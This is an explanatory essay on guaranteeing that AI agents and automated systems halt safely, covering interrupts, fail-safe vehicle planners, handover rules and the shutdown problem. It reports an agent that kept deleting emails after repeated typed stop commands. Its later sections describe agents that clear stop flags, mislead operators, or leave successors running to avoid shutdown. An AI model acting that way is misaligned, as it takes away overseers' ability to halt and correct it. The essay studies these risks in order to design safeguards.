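At event 3, all three agents may be idle, so a supervisor that only asked whether they were idle could wrongly conclude that the work had ended. But the copier is still waiting for an acknowledgement of the request in transit, so it can't yet acknowledge the planner, and the planner can't yet acknowledge the supervisor. The supervisor's count reaches zero only at event 9, when all the work has ended.

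Event 6 shows why the third rule is necessary. The copier owes one acknowledgement to the planner and one to the checker. If it acknowledged the planner's message first, the planner could acknowledge the supervisor's, and the supervisor would conclude that everything had finished even though the checker might still be working. The copier and the checker would also each wait for an acknowledgement from the other, and neither could send it.

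To prove that the supervisor never makes this mistake, Dijkstra and Scholten link each agent that still owes an acknowledgement to the one that first gave it work. These links form a tree with the supervisor at its root, so as long as any agent owes an acknowledgement, the supervisor is still waiting for one. They also prove that the supervisor's count reaches zero after the work ends. The total number of outstanding acknowledgements is a ranking function, because no new messages can raise it and each acknowledgement lowers it by one. TLA+'s *EWD687a* (2021) is a machine-checkable version of the algorithm.

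The method doubles the number of messages. According to *System Description for a Scalable, Fault-Tolerant, Distributed Garbage Collector*, for any such algorithm, some computations need at least one control message for each ordinary message.

Dijkstra and Scholten assume that the agents send finitely many messages and that no agent delays forever. If the copier crashes at event 5, the planner waits forever for its acknowledgement, and the supervisor never reports that the work has ended. This is safer than a false report, but the operator can't tell whether the work has ended. The garbage collector's designers modified the algorithm to tolerate failures, and *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm* (2026) starts from another method.

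The algorithm only detects that work has ended, so the migration also needs the stop signal to end it. Suppose the supervisor signals all three agents at once and they finish cleaning up within 52 seconds. In the worst case, the checker acknowledges the copier's message, then the copier acknowledges the planner's, and then the planner acknowledges the supervisor's. If each acknowledgement takes up to 2 seconds, the supervisor can confirm the halt within 58 seconds. An agent that exits early needs something to acknowledge late messages on its behalf.

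### A central pool of messages

A simpler test is possible when one program handles all the messages. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns an agent to each function of a C program. Each agent writes a formal contract stating what its function requires and guarantees. Changing one contract may require changing others, so agents that have finished often have to start again.

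The agents communicate through an orchestrator, which holds their messages as events in a pool. Each agent is working, idle, waiting for its turn, or permanently ended. The orchestrator finishes when every agent is idle or ended and the pool is empty. It also finishes when every agent has ended, discarding any remaining events.

At event 3 in the migration example, the copier's request would be in the pool, so the orchestrator would detect that work remained. The orchestrator needs no acknowledgements, but it must read the agents' states and the pool together. If it read the pool first and an agent then added an event before becoming idle, it could finish too early. The test covers only what passes through the orchestrator. VERDICT's agents can use a command line, and a program that one of them left running in the background would not appear in the pool.

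Lin and colleagues guarantee termination by limiting the length of each working round and the number of rounds per agent. Their largest test had 210 functions and allowed 24 rounds for each, or 5,040 in all. The two finishing conditions leave one case unclear. If one agent has ended with an event still addressed to it and the others are idle, the pool isn't empty and not all the agents have ended. The orchestrator has to discard such events as well, or it could wait forever.

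An agent that has used up its rounds may also leave its work unfinished. Lin and colleagues therefore claim correct results only for parts of the program where every agent is idle, every proof is complete and no event is pending.

### Typed instructions and interrupts

Many people would try to stop a language-model agent by typing "stop". In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* recounts that she asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The inbox was so large that the software compressed the earlier conversation to make room. This removed her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

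According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there. By then the agent had deleted more than 200 emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes this account to Yue.

A typed instruction becomes part of the text that the model reads. To stop the agent, the software has to pass the instruction to the model, keep it in the text for as long as it matters, and wait for the model to produce an answer that ends the loop. No theorem guarantees that the model will produce that answer, so researchers can only measure how often it does. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tested whether an agent carrying out an attack would stop when it read text placed in its path. The reported success rate was 98.11 per cent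 in one set-up with Grok-4.3 and 82.76 per cent in another with GPT-5.2.

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) set up a test closer to the migration, using harmless multi-step tasks. A halt message appeared in the conversation after the agent's first or second command, and the agent passed only if it issued no further commands. The design has 20 trials for each way of delivering the halt, so even 20 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of almost 14 per cent.

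An interrupt is a stop signal that ordinary software handles outside the model. In the migration harness, it could set a flag that the loop checks before each model call and each tool call:

```
while not done:
    if stop_flag: break
    call = ask_model(limit=10)
    if stop_flag: break
    run_tool(call, limit=30)
clean_up(limit=20)
```

Once the flag is set, the current call ends within 30 seconds, the loop exits at the next check and the clean-up begins. Together with 2 seconds for delivery, these steps give the bound of 52 seconds. The proof holds for any model output, provided the limits work and the agent can't clear the flag or change the code. A proof for the typed instruction would need to cover the model's response to every possible conversation.

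The operator can still trigger an interrupt from the keyboard. OpenClaw's documentation now lists 20 English phrases, including all three of Yue's, that abort a task if the user sends one as a separate message. The list may have been shorter in February, when readers told her that a plain "stop" was built into the software, according to Tom's Hardware. A longer sentence such as "stop deleting those" is not on the list, so a user can't rely on it to interrupt the task.

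Different interrupts may also reach different agents. In OpenClaw, the command "/stop" clears the queue and also cancels the agent's active sub-agents, while "chat.abort" without a run number leaves the sub-agents running. If the software can't cancel everything, it reports an error instead of a successful stop.

A typed message before an interrupt can still be useful because it lets the model finish a sentence or record what it was doing. If the harness allows 5 seconds for this and then sets the flag regardless, the bound rises from 52 to 57 seconds.

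### A proved response time for an operating-system kernel

An operating system kernel has a similar problem on a much shorter timescale. When a device sends an interrupt, the kernel may be in the middle of work that it can't safely abandon. The seL4 kernel has a machine-checked proof that its code follows its specification. While that code is running, the kernel checks for interrupts only at set points in long operations and just before it returns control to an ordinary program, much as the migration harness checks between tool calls.

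In *Timing Analysis of a Protected Operating System Kernel* (2011), Blackham, Shi and colleagues calculated the kernel's longest possible response time to an interrupt. This is the longest time the kernel can run before it handles the interrupt, plus the time it needs to pass the interrupt to a program. In a *closed* system, where the designer controls all the software and avoids slow operations, the total is 387.4 + 104.7 = 492.1 microseconds, or about half a millisecond. In an *open* system, which may run any software, it is 1.74 milliseconds. The slowest operation there is deleting a collection of up to 1,024 address spaces, the separate areas of memory that programs use.

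Some kernel operations originally had no time limit because their running time depended on how many objects or waiting tasks the system contained. Because of the analysis, the team rewrote these operations and added more points at which the kernel checks for interrupts.

These figures apply to one processor, an 800 MHz ARM Cortex-A8, with its second-level cache and branch prediction switched off. Blackham and colleagues set the iteration limits for the kernel's 56 loops by hand and excluded some paths that they judged impossible. They had not yet repeated the formal verification for the parts of the kernel they changed. The calculated time bounds, 387.4 microseconds for the closed system and 1,634.8 for the open one, are also conservative. When the team tried to reproduce the slowest system calls on the real processor, the calls took 46.4 and 305.2 microseconds respectively.

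A supervisor for the migration could run as the highest-priority program on such a kernel. It would then receive the stop signal within half a millisecond, about one hundred-thousandth of 52 seconds. But the kernel's guarantee covers only this step, and nearly all of the stop latency comes after it.

Later work replaced the hand-set loop limits with proved ones. But Arm stopped publishing the instruction timings that the analysis needed, as Trustworthy Systems' *WCET* explains, and developers kept changing the kernel. In July 2026, Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues wrote in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* that the original analysis had become meaningless for the current version and that seL4 had lost its hard real-time guarantees.

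Sillitoe and colleagues can now analyse the whole kernel again, on a processor with an open design. They have so far used placeholder values, such as ten passes for every loop, so their result of 21 million processor cycles is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. They expect to have proved instruction timings in the first quarter of 2027.

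## Safe states and handing control back to people

Stopping an AI system immediately can cause the harm that the operator pressed the stop button to prevent. If an agent moving customer records between databases stops after deleting a batch from the old database but before writing it to the new one, those records are in neither. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway endangers its passengers and the drivers behind it.

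A stop requirement should therefore specify the state the system must end in. A system is in a safe state if people can leave it alone without it causing harm. For the migration, this might mean that no batch is half-written, no table is locked and the record of moved batches is accurate. Automated vehicle engineers use the term *minimal risk condition*, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives stopping on the road shoulder as an example. This term is rightly more modest than "safe state", because passing traffic can still hit a car on the shoulder.

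### Keeping a safe state within reach

The operator may press stop at any moment, so the system needs a fallback from every state it enters. A fallback is a course of action that reaches a safe state within d seconds and does no harm on the way. It must work whatever happens around the system, within stated assumptions, so a fallback that works only if another driver happens to make room doesn't count.

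Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 metres before it starts to brake and 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking. It therefore needs 50 metres and 4.5 seconds to stop.

If a broken-down lorry blocks the road 40 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car will hit the lorry at 10 m/s even if it reacts immediately. A monitor that checks only for collisions would report the problem too late, because the collision is already unavoidable before it happens.

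Behind a moving vehicle, the car needs less room, because the vehicle in front also takes some distance to stop. If the car has speed v, reaction time δ and braking rate a, and the vehicle in front has speed w and a braking rate b at least as high as a, the safe distance is

vδ + v²/(2a) − w²/(2b)

If both vehicles have the same speed and brakes, this distance is only the 10 metres the car covers while reacting. If the vehicle in front can brake at 8 m/s², the distance is 25 metres.

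### A plan with its fallback attached

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (2021), describe a way to keep a fallback available at all times. The program that plans the car's route through traffic can be of any kind, including a learned one. A separate verifier repeats these steps several times a second:

1. It takes the trajectory that the planner proposes.
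2. It calculates every position that other road users could legally occupy at each later time.
3. It finds the last point on the trajectory from which the car can certainly still avoid all those positions, and discards the rest.
4. It computes a fallback from that point, by braking or swerving.

If all the steps succeed, the car adopts the shortened trajectory and its fallback. Otherwise it keeps its current trajectory and fallback, and carries out that fallback when it reaches the point where the fallback begins, unless the verifier has approved a new plan by then.

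The proof is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, where its fallback is to stay put. Suppose that in some cycle it has a verified plan and fallback. In the next cycle, it either adopts a new verified pair or continues with the old one, so it still has a verified pair. The proof holds for any planner, including one that drives badly.

Suppose the car in the braking example is 56 metres from the lorry, and the planner proposes to continue at 20 m/s in quarter-second stretches. After the first stretch, the car would be 51 metres away and would need 50 metres to stop, so the verifier accepts the plan and stores the fallback "brake from there". The second stretch would leave only 46 metres, so the verifier rejects it. The car then carries out the stored fallback and stops one metre short of the lorry.

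The same mechanism can also be used to stop the car on a signal. Once the signal arrives, the verifier rejects every new plan, and the car in this example stops within 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75 seconds. Pek and Althoff start each fallback as late as possible so that the safety system doesn't interfere unnecessarily. In one of their tests, the fallback began seven seconds into the planned trajectory. A car with a short time limit for stopping would need an earlier fallback.

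Their definition of safety also doesn't require stopping. They call a state safe if a collision-free trajectory leads from it to another safe state, so a car that follows another at a sufficient distance can remain safe without ever stopping. A stop requirement must add that the fallback ends at a standstill within d seconds. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) includes a similar limit. Its robot always keeps a fallback that reaches a chosen set of recovery states within a fixed number of time steps, and uses it when its estimate of its position and surroundings becomes unreliable.

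A gentle fallback takes longer than a harsh one, so the verifier must check further ahead. According to *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), the designer has to weigh comfort during the fallback against how often the car will need it. A car that always braked at 2 m/s² would need 110 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and the verifier would have to reject many ordinary plans.

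The search for a new plan may run late. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) offers three substitutes for that case: the latest safe intermediate result, a part of the previous solution that is still valid, or a separately computed trajectory that stops the car. Under Pek and Althoff's rule, a late answer can count as a failed one, so the engineer doesn't have to prove that the search always finishes.

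### Tests with a BMW

Pek and Althoff tested their verifier in 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series. In one, they replaced the planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The verifier's fallback stopped the BMW directly in front of a foam car they had placed in the lane. In others, the BMW swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated car that cut in and braked, and into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian whose movements were simulated. The BMW avoided a collision in every experiment, and verification took 13 to 26 milliseconds in the three they describe in detail.

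The dense-traffic study ran the verifier on recordings of human drivers on a 17-kilometre route near Munich. On the drive with the most failures, the verifier found a fallback in 6,056 of 6,157 checks, or 98.4 per cent. Of the other 101 checks, 47 involved unsafe situations, most often because the driver was too close to the vehicle in front. The remaining 54 were false alarms. In 33 of them, the verifier lacked right-of-way rules and so allowed for cars coming from directions where they would have had to wait. In 14, the software failed to compute a fallback that existed.

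The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30 per cent. These figures suggest that the verifier would rarely annoy a passenger, but they can't show how many accidents it would prevent, because the verifier never controlled the car in that traffic.

### Assumptions about other drivers

The guarantee covers only what other road users may legally do. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call this *legal safety*. In the earlier example with equal speeds and brakes, the safe distance was 10 metres, but the car behind would need the full 50 metres if the vehicle in front crashed into a stationary queue and stopped instantly.

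The assumption matters most when the fallback is to brake. When the car stays in its lane, the calculation leaves out the vehicles behind it, because the law requires them to keep their distance. A driver looking at a phone may still run into the braking car, and the proof would remain valid. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* also notes that the fail-safe manoeuvre might itself cause a collision when others don't follow the rules.

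Other versions of the method depend on similar conditions. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) assumes that the car starts in a safe state, and that its calculation of where others can go is either exact or includes too much. The proof in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles via Online Learning-Based* (2025) requires that, after the planned period ends, controlled braking keeps the car safe and human drivers are not extremely irrational or deliberately hostile.

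### A simple program behind a complex one

The idea of backing up a complex program with a simple, verified one predates these planners. Lui Sha described it in 2001 in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and engineers call it the Simplex architecture. The University of Illinois slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, adapted from Sha's, show three parts: a complex subsystem that performs well but is less reliable, a simple one that performs worse but is highly reliable, and logic that checks for safety and switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a general technique for combining two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

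For example, suppose an engineer has a fast sorting program that nobody has verified and a slow one that has been proved correct. The system gives the fast program a copy of the list and a time limit, then checks that the result is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow program sorts the original list. The final result is correct whatever the fast program does, and it would still be correct if a person sorted the list in place of the fast program.

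Sorting 1,000 items takes about 10,000 comparisons with a fast method, while bubble sort, which is slower but easy to verify, may need 499,500. A deadline has to allow for the fast program's full time limit, the check and the bubble sort, although most runs will finish much sooner.

A bad list does no harm until somebody uses it, so the system can check it after the fast program has finished. A program that controls a car has already moved the car by then, so the system must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the car to safety. This is why the stopping distance matters. For the migration, the complex part is the language model that decides what to do next, and the simple part could be a short script that undoes the unfinished batch, releases the locks and exits.

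### Batches that commit or roll back

Databases provide a fallback of this kind. A *transaction* is a group of changes that the database applies completely or not at all. The agent opens a transaction, writes all the records in a batch and commits. If the agent halts before committing, the database rolls the batch back, and after a crash the database uses its log to do the same. The harness should write the note "batch 57 has moved" in the same transaction as the batch. Otherwise a crash between the two writes would leave the harness's record of progress wrong.

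A transaction normally covers only one database, and the migration has two. Two-phase commit can make both databases commit together. Each one first reports that it is ready, then waits for a coordinating program to send the decision to commit or roll back. If the coordinator crashes during this wait, neither database can safely commit or roll back on its own, and both may keep the records locked until the coordinator recovers. The system then has no guarantee of reaching a safe state within any fixed time.

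The company can avoid that state by copying records instead of moving them. The old database stays complete, and the billing software keeps using it, until all 100 batches have arrived and passed their checks. The agent can therefore halt after any whole batch and leave the company with a full set of working records.

The time needed to roll back a batch corresponds to the car's stopping distance. If the database can undo 500 records a second, rolling back a batch of 10,000 takes 20 seconds and a batch of 50,000 takes 100 seconds. If rollback is limited to 60 seconds, the harness should split the larger batch before starting it, just as the verifier rejects a plan that would bring the car too close to the lorry.

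A database rollback can't unsend an email. If the agent has to tell customers that their accounts have moved, the harness should allow the email only once the accounts have moved and the agent can safely halt right after sending it.

### Requesting, accepting and transferring control

After an agent reaches a safe state, a person may soon need to take over, for example to finish an interrupted migration or move a stopped car. The handover protocol can itself fail. If the agent gives up control before the operator is ready, nobody is in control. Both may change the same records if the operator starts work before the agent has stopped.

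For the migration, the protocol could have these steps:

- **Request.** The harness asks the operator to take over and shows which batches have moved.
- **Acknowledgement.** The operator accepts by typing the number of the last complete batch, which makes it harder to accept without looking.
- **Transfer.** A supervisor program withdraws the agent's access to both databases, waits until no request is still running and only then gives control to the operator.
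- **Fallback.** If no acknowledgement arrives in time, the harness rolls back the open batch, releases the locks and halts.

The fallback makes it possible to prove something without knowing how the operator will behave. "The operator has control within 300 seconds of a request" depends on somebody being at the desk. The following requirement doesn't:

□(request → ◇[0,300] (control ∨ safe))

Here ∨ means "or", and *safe* means that the system is in a safe state. If the rollback and halt take at most 60 seconds, the harness must begin them no later than 240 seconds after the request. The transfer also takes time, so the harness should accept an acknowledgement only if it can complete the transfer before the limit. If the operator answers after the rollback has begun, the simplest rule is to finish the rollback before acting on the answer.

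The proof covers only the machine's side of the handover. It can establish that the operator has typed the right number and has access to the databases, but not that the operator understands why batch 41 failed. The company also has to check that the safe state stays safe for as long as it may take someone to arrive.

### Ten seconds for the driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how an automated car hands control back to its driver. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists. When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a *transition demand* and continues to drive. It must make the warning more urgent within four seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the system starts a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which stops the car. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless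 a severe failure occurs, in which case it may start at once.

Deceleration during the manoeuvre should not normally exceed 4 m/s². The table shows how long a stop takes if the system keeps its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at that rate in a straight line.

| | From 60 km/h | From 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the ten-second wait | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking time | 4.2 s | 9.0 s |
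| Braking distance | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total | 14.2 s and 201 m | 19.0 s and 524 m |

These are close to the shortest times that the rules allow in normal operation. The ten seconds give the driver a chance to respond, but the paragraph that sets them gives no deadline for starting the manoeuvre, so it isn't a bounded response requirement. The regulation is stricter about events that the system knows of in advance, such as the end of the motorway. The system must then issue the demand early enough to stop the car before that point, even if the driver never reacts.

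The car must stop where the risk is lowest, as far as circumstances allow, which may be the hard shoulder or, if necessary, its own lane. A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre. After the stop, the hazard lights stay on and the car can't move off without manual input. The driver also can't switch the system on again until the engine next starts, which puts into practice the requirement that a halted system stay halted.

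The United Nations regulation also requires the system to check that the driver is available to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second, the system must issue a transition demand. It must also monitor signs of alertness, such as blinking or deliberate movements, and treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two in the past 30 seconds. It then warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before issuing the demand, and may wait another 10 seconds before braking. If a driver falls asleep at 130 km/h, the car may therefore continue for 55 seconds, then brake for another nine, covering more than two kilometres in total.

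During a transition demand, holding the wheel switches the system off only if the driver is also attentive, for example looking at the road, or is actively steering, braking or accelerating. The system must not treat an accidental touch as an acknowledgement.

In experiments, most people need less than ten seconds to take over from automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, in which the average times were mostly a few seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already practised a takeover and when the warning included sound or vibration. Using a hand-held device slowed them down.

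Average take-over time is of little use for a guarantee, because the slowest drivers matter most. Studies also usually measure take-over time only up to the first action on the wheel or pedals, and a driver who has grabbed the wheel may still not have noticed a motorcycle alongside. No experiment can establish a maximum take-over time for all drivers, so the minimum risk manoeuvre has to be safe without the driver's help.

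A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel can't hand control to a driver. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that they should enter into force in January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an amendment to the draft, proposed in May, that would specify "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of its tables, with a deceleration of 4 m/s².

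### The stop button in European law

The European Union's AI Act sets a more general rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it halt in a safe state.

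Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit for stopping a system and doesn't define a safe state. A provider could argue that taking ten minutes to stop complies, but the article also requires oversight to be effective, and a stop that slow would hardly be effective for a system that can do serious harm in a minute. The provider therefore has to choose a time limit and a safe state for each system and be ready to justify them. The Act leaves requirements for cars mainly to vehicle law, and an agent that only moves customer records would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it.

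The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duty now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws.

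## Systems that have a reason to keep running

The proof that the migration agent halts within 52 seconds of a press assumes that the agent can't clear the stop flag or change the harness's code. An engineer can break that assumption by accident, for instance by leaving an administrator password in a script. An agent with a goal may also break the assumption deliberately, because it can achieve more if it keeps running.

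An agent can have a reason to prevent its shutdown without fearing it. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose the agent chooses whatever actions it expects to move the most batches. It has moved 40 when it reads a message that the operator is about to stop it. It expects a total of 40 if it does nothing and 100 if it runs a command that prevents the harness from reading the flag. Comparing these totals is enough for it to choose the command.

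If the agent disables the flag, the proof is still valid but no longer applies, because it assumes that the flag works. A faulty disk can also break an assumption, but only by chance, while an agent can search for the assumption that is easiest to break. Records of past accidents will therefore underestimate how often the flag fails when the agent gains from disabling it.

Limits enforced from outside deny an agent the means to resist shutdown, even if it has a reason to keep running. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that can't prevent people from switching it off, whatever its goals. An agent that can run commands and use the web may find a way to interfere, so designers would also want to remove its motive for doing so.

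Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that the motive to keep running arises for most goals in a certain mathematical sense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains the result with an agent that can either shut down permanently or enter one of two rooms, where it will have further choices. Suppose the agent could stay in any of four places or in the shutdown state, and each of the five is equally likely to be the best under a randomly chosen goal. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward then shuts down for only one goal in five.

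A system with a kind goal may still have a motive to keep running. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that an agent devoted to human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity but may have a reason to manage the few people who can stop it. If the migration agent is convinced that finishing serves the company best, it may tell the operator that all is well.

### A timer built into the reward

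In 2022 David Dalrymple described how a *shutdown timer* can make stopping by a fixed time T the best policy for an agent. The task can give a total reward of between zero and G by then, and the designer adds a penalty of k × G if the agent is still running at T. The proof assumes that at least one policy guarantees shutdown by T.

That policy never incurs the penalty, so its expected total is at least zero. Now suppose that an optimal policy is still running at T with probability p. It earns at most G from the task and loses kG with probability p, so its expected total is at most G − pkG. An optimal policy does at least as well as any other, so

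G − pkG ≥ 0, and therefore p ≤ 1/k

Suppose the migration agent has 10 minutes to copy as many batches as it can. It gets one point per batch, and at 30 seconds each it can copy at most 20. With k = 1,000, the penalty for still running after 10 minutes is 20,000 points, and an optimal agent overruns with probability at most one in 1,000. The true probability is usually lower. If some policy is certain to stop in time and copies 18 batches, risking an overrun can gain at most two more points, so the probability of overrunning is at most 2/20,000, or one in 10,000.

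The agent can't gain by interfering with the trigger, because time T arrives whatever it does. It also has no reason to falsify its own clock, because it evaluates that plan by its current reward, which depends on the true time, and a false clock would make it incur the penalty.

### Objections to the timer

A real agent can't be certain what time it is or whether it has shut down. Critics argued that it would therefore have a reason to keep some influence after its shutdown, for example by leaving behind a program that switches it off again if necessary. Dalrymple replied that an agent with a policy that is certain to work doesn't need such a safeguard. If even the best policy fails with a small probability ε, the same derivation gives p ≤ 1/k + ε. He guessed that the safeguard would not be worthwhile as long as 1/k is at least ε.

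The migration example shows why k should not be too large. Suppose ε is one in 10,000. With k = 1,000, the expected penalty is 2 points, so the agent would give up at most two batches to be completely sure of shutting down. With k = 1,000,000, the expected penalty is 2,000 points, 100 times the most the task can earn, and the agent might spend all 10 minutes making sure it shuts down.

The critics answered that having to spend resources won't restrain an agent that has finished early. If it has copied every batch and has five minutes left, it has no better use for the time than reducing the small remaining risk. One suggestion was to give the agent a target that counts as good enough. Dalrymple thought this would combine well with the timer, perhaps with an instruction to use as little energy as possible once the agent has reached the target.

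The agent could also create a successor with no time limit. Dalrymple's point about cost applies if the successor's only purpose is to make the shutdown more certain, but it may also help with the task. A longer-lived program might offer the migration agent extra computing power now in return for a password that the program can use next week. Dalrymple accepted this objection. The timer removes the general reason to keep running that an agent with an unlimited future has, but not the incentives that come from the task itself. A broad definition of *halted* would penalise the agent for leaving a sub-agent running, but not for giving away a password.

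Until T, the agent still loses by stopping. Dalrymple considered a 10-minute agent that could protect itself from interruption in two minutes. In the migration, spending those two minutes on protection would reduce the agent's output from 20 batches to 16. If an early stop would leave it with nothing, protection is worthwhile when the chance of an early stop is above 20 per cent, because the agent would then expect fewer than 16 batches without protection. A plan that takes a day, such as seizing control of a data centre, would be useless to this agent. The timer can therefore help an agent meet a deadline, but it doesn't ensure that a stop button will work before then.

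The most serious objection is that the theorem is about optimal policies, which training rarely produces. If a policy's expected total is s points below the optimum, the bound becomes (G + s)/(kG). A shortfall of 100 points in the migration would raise the bound from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. But each failure to stop deducts 20,000 points, so an engineer can't calculate the shortfall without knowing how often the agent fails to stop. An engineer who measures that rate directly needs about 3,000 independent test runs without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it is below one in 1,000, and the theorem then adds little.

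Training may also produce an agent whose goal matches the timed reward during training but has no time limit in unfamiliar situations. Dalrymple considered this the main obstacle to using the timer in practice.

### The shutdown problem

A stop button is harder to build into an agent's goals than a timer, because the agent can influence whether someone presses it. Nate Soares and colleagues posed the *shutdown problem* in 2015. In Thornley's version, the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

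Suppose the designer tries to keep the migration agent from resisting shutdown by giving it 30 points for being stopped, on top of one point per batch. With 60 batches left, the agent scores more by disabling the stop button. With 10 left, it scores more if someone presses the button, so it may damage a record where the operator will notice. It has no reason to interfere only when exactly 30 batches are left.

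Thornley proved three theorems that show how general this difficulty is. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely, without affecting anything else. The First Theorem says that the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers the button to stay unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers that. The proof assumes several conditions that seem harmless, such as that the agent's preferences are consistent, that a better chance of a preferred outcome counts as better, and that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

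The Second Theorem suggests that any agent that distinguishes outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The Third Theorem concerns patience. A useful agent has to care about later results, but the more it cares about them, the more it will give up now to influence the button. Suppose the agent can lower the chance that the button is pressed from 50 to 10 per cent, and it will make 40 more batches later if the button isn't pressed. It would give up as many as 0.4 × 40 = 16 batches now to lower that chance, or at most eight if it valued later batches half as much as current ones.

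Designers can be sure that an agent will leave the shutdown button alone only if they make it violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. In an initial review, Thornley found no condition that a useful agent could clearly learn to violate and whose violation would clearly help with shutdown.

### An agent that is unsure what people want

In the *off-switch game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an agent has a reason to value its off switch because it is designed to satisfy the human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

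Suppose the migration agent is considering deleting an old table. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that deletion will gain the company 10 points and a 40 per cent chance that it will lose the company 10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for a human who knows the right answer is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average, because the human permits the deletion when it helps and stops it when it doesn't. In general, waiting for a human who always chooses correctly is at least as good as acting at once or switching off, as long as the wait itself loses no points.

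Whether the agent defers depends on how its doubts compare with the human's reliability. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 10q points, so the agent defers as long as q is below 40 per cent. If the agent is 99 per cent sure that the deletion helps, acting is worth 9.8 points and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10q, so it defers only if the human is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. An agent that has learned a lot about its users, or wrongly believes that it has, may therefore stop deferring.

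To verify the condition in a trained network, an engineer would have to show that the network represents uncertainty about human wishes, that this uncertainty governs its actions, and that further learning won't remove it too soon. A language model can write that it is unsure and then act as if it were certain. Tests can show that it defers in particular cases, but no established method can determine from the network's weights why it defers.

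### Preferences only between runs of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025, revised January 2026) proposes dropping the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It may prefer moving 80 batches in an hour to moving 60 in an hour, but it has no preference between either of these and moving 100 in two hours.

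Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. A POST-agent has preferences only between runs of the same length, so it would choose at random between two runs of certain but different lengths. A real agent never faces that choice, because each action leaves some chance of an early stop and some chance of a late one, so the definition does not imply that it would resist shutdown at random. Thornley proves that, under further conditions that competent agents should meet, a POST-agent never gives anything up just to make one length more likely. Under a few more conditions, it compares its options by adding up what each would achieve at every possible length, ignoring how likely each length is.

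Thornley's example is an agent whose only goal is paperclips and which may run for one or two steps. The last row of the table is a problem case.

| Option | Total if it runs one step | Total if it runs two steps | Expected total | Sum that ignores the chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90%) | 3 (10%) | 1.2 | 4 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10%) | 2 (90%) | 1.8 | 2 |
| Resist, and learn from success that it is powerful | 0 (10%) | 10 (90%) | 9 | 10 |

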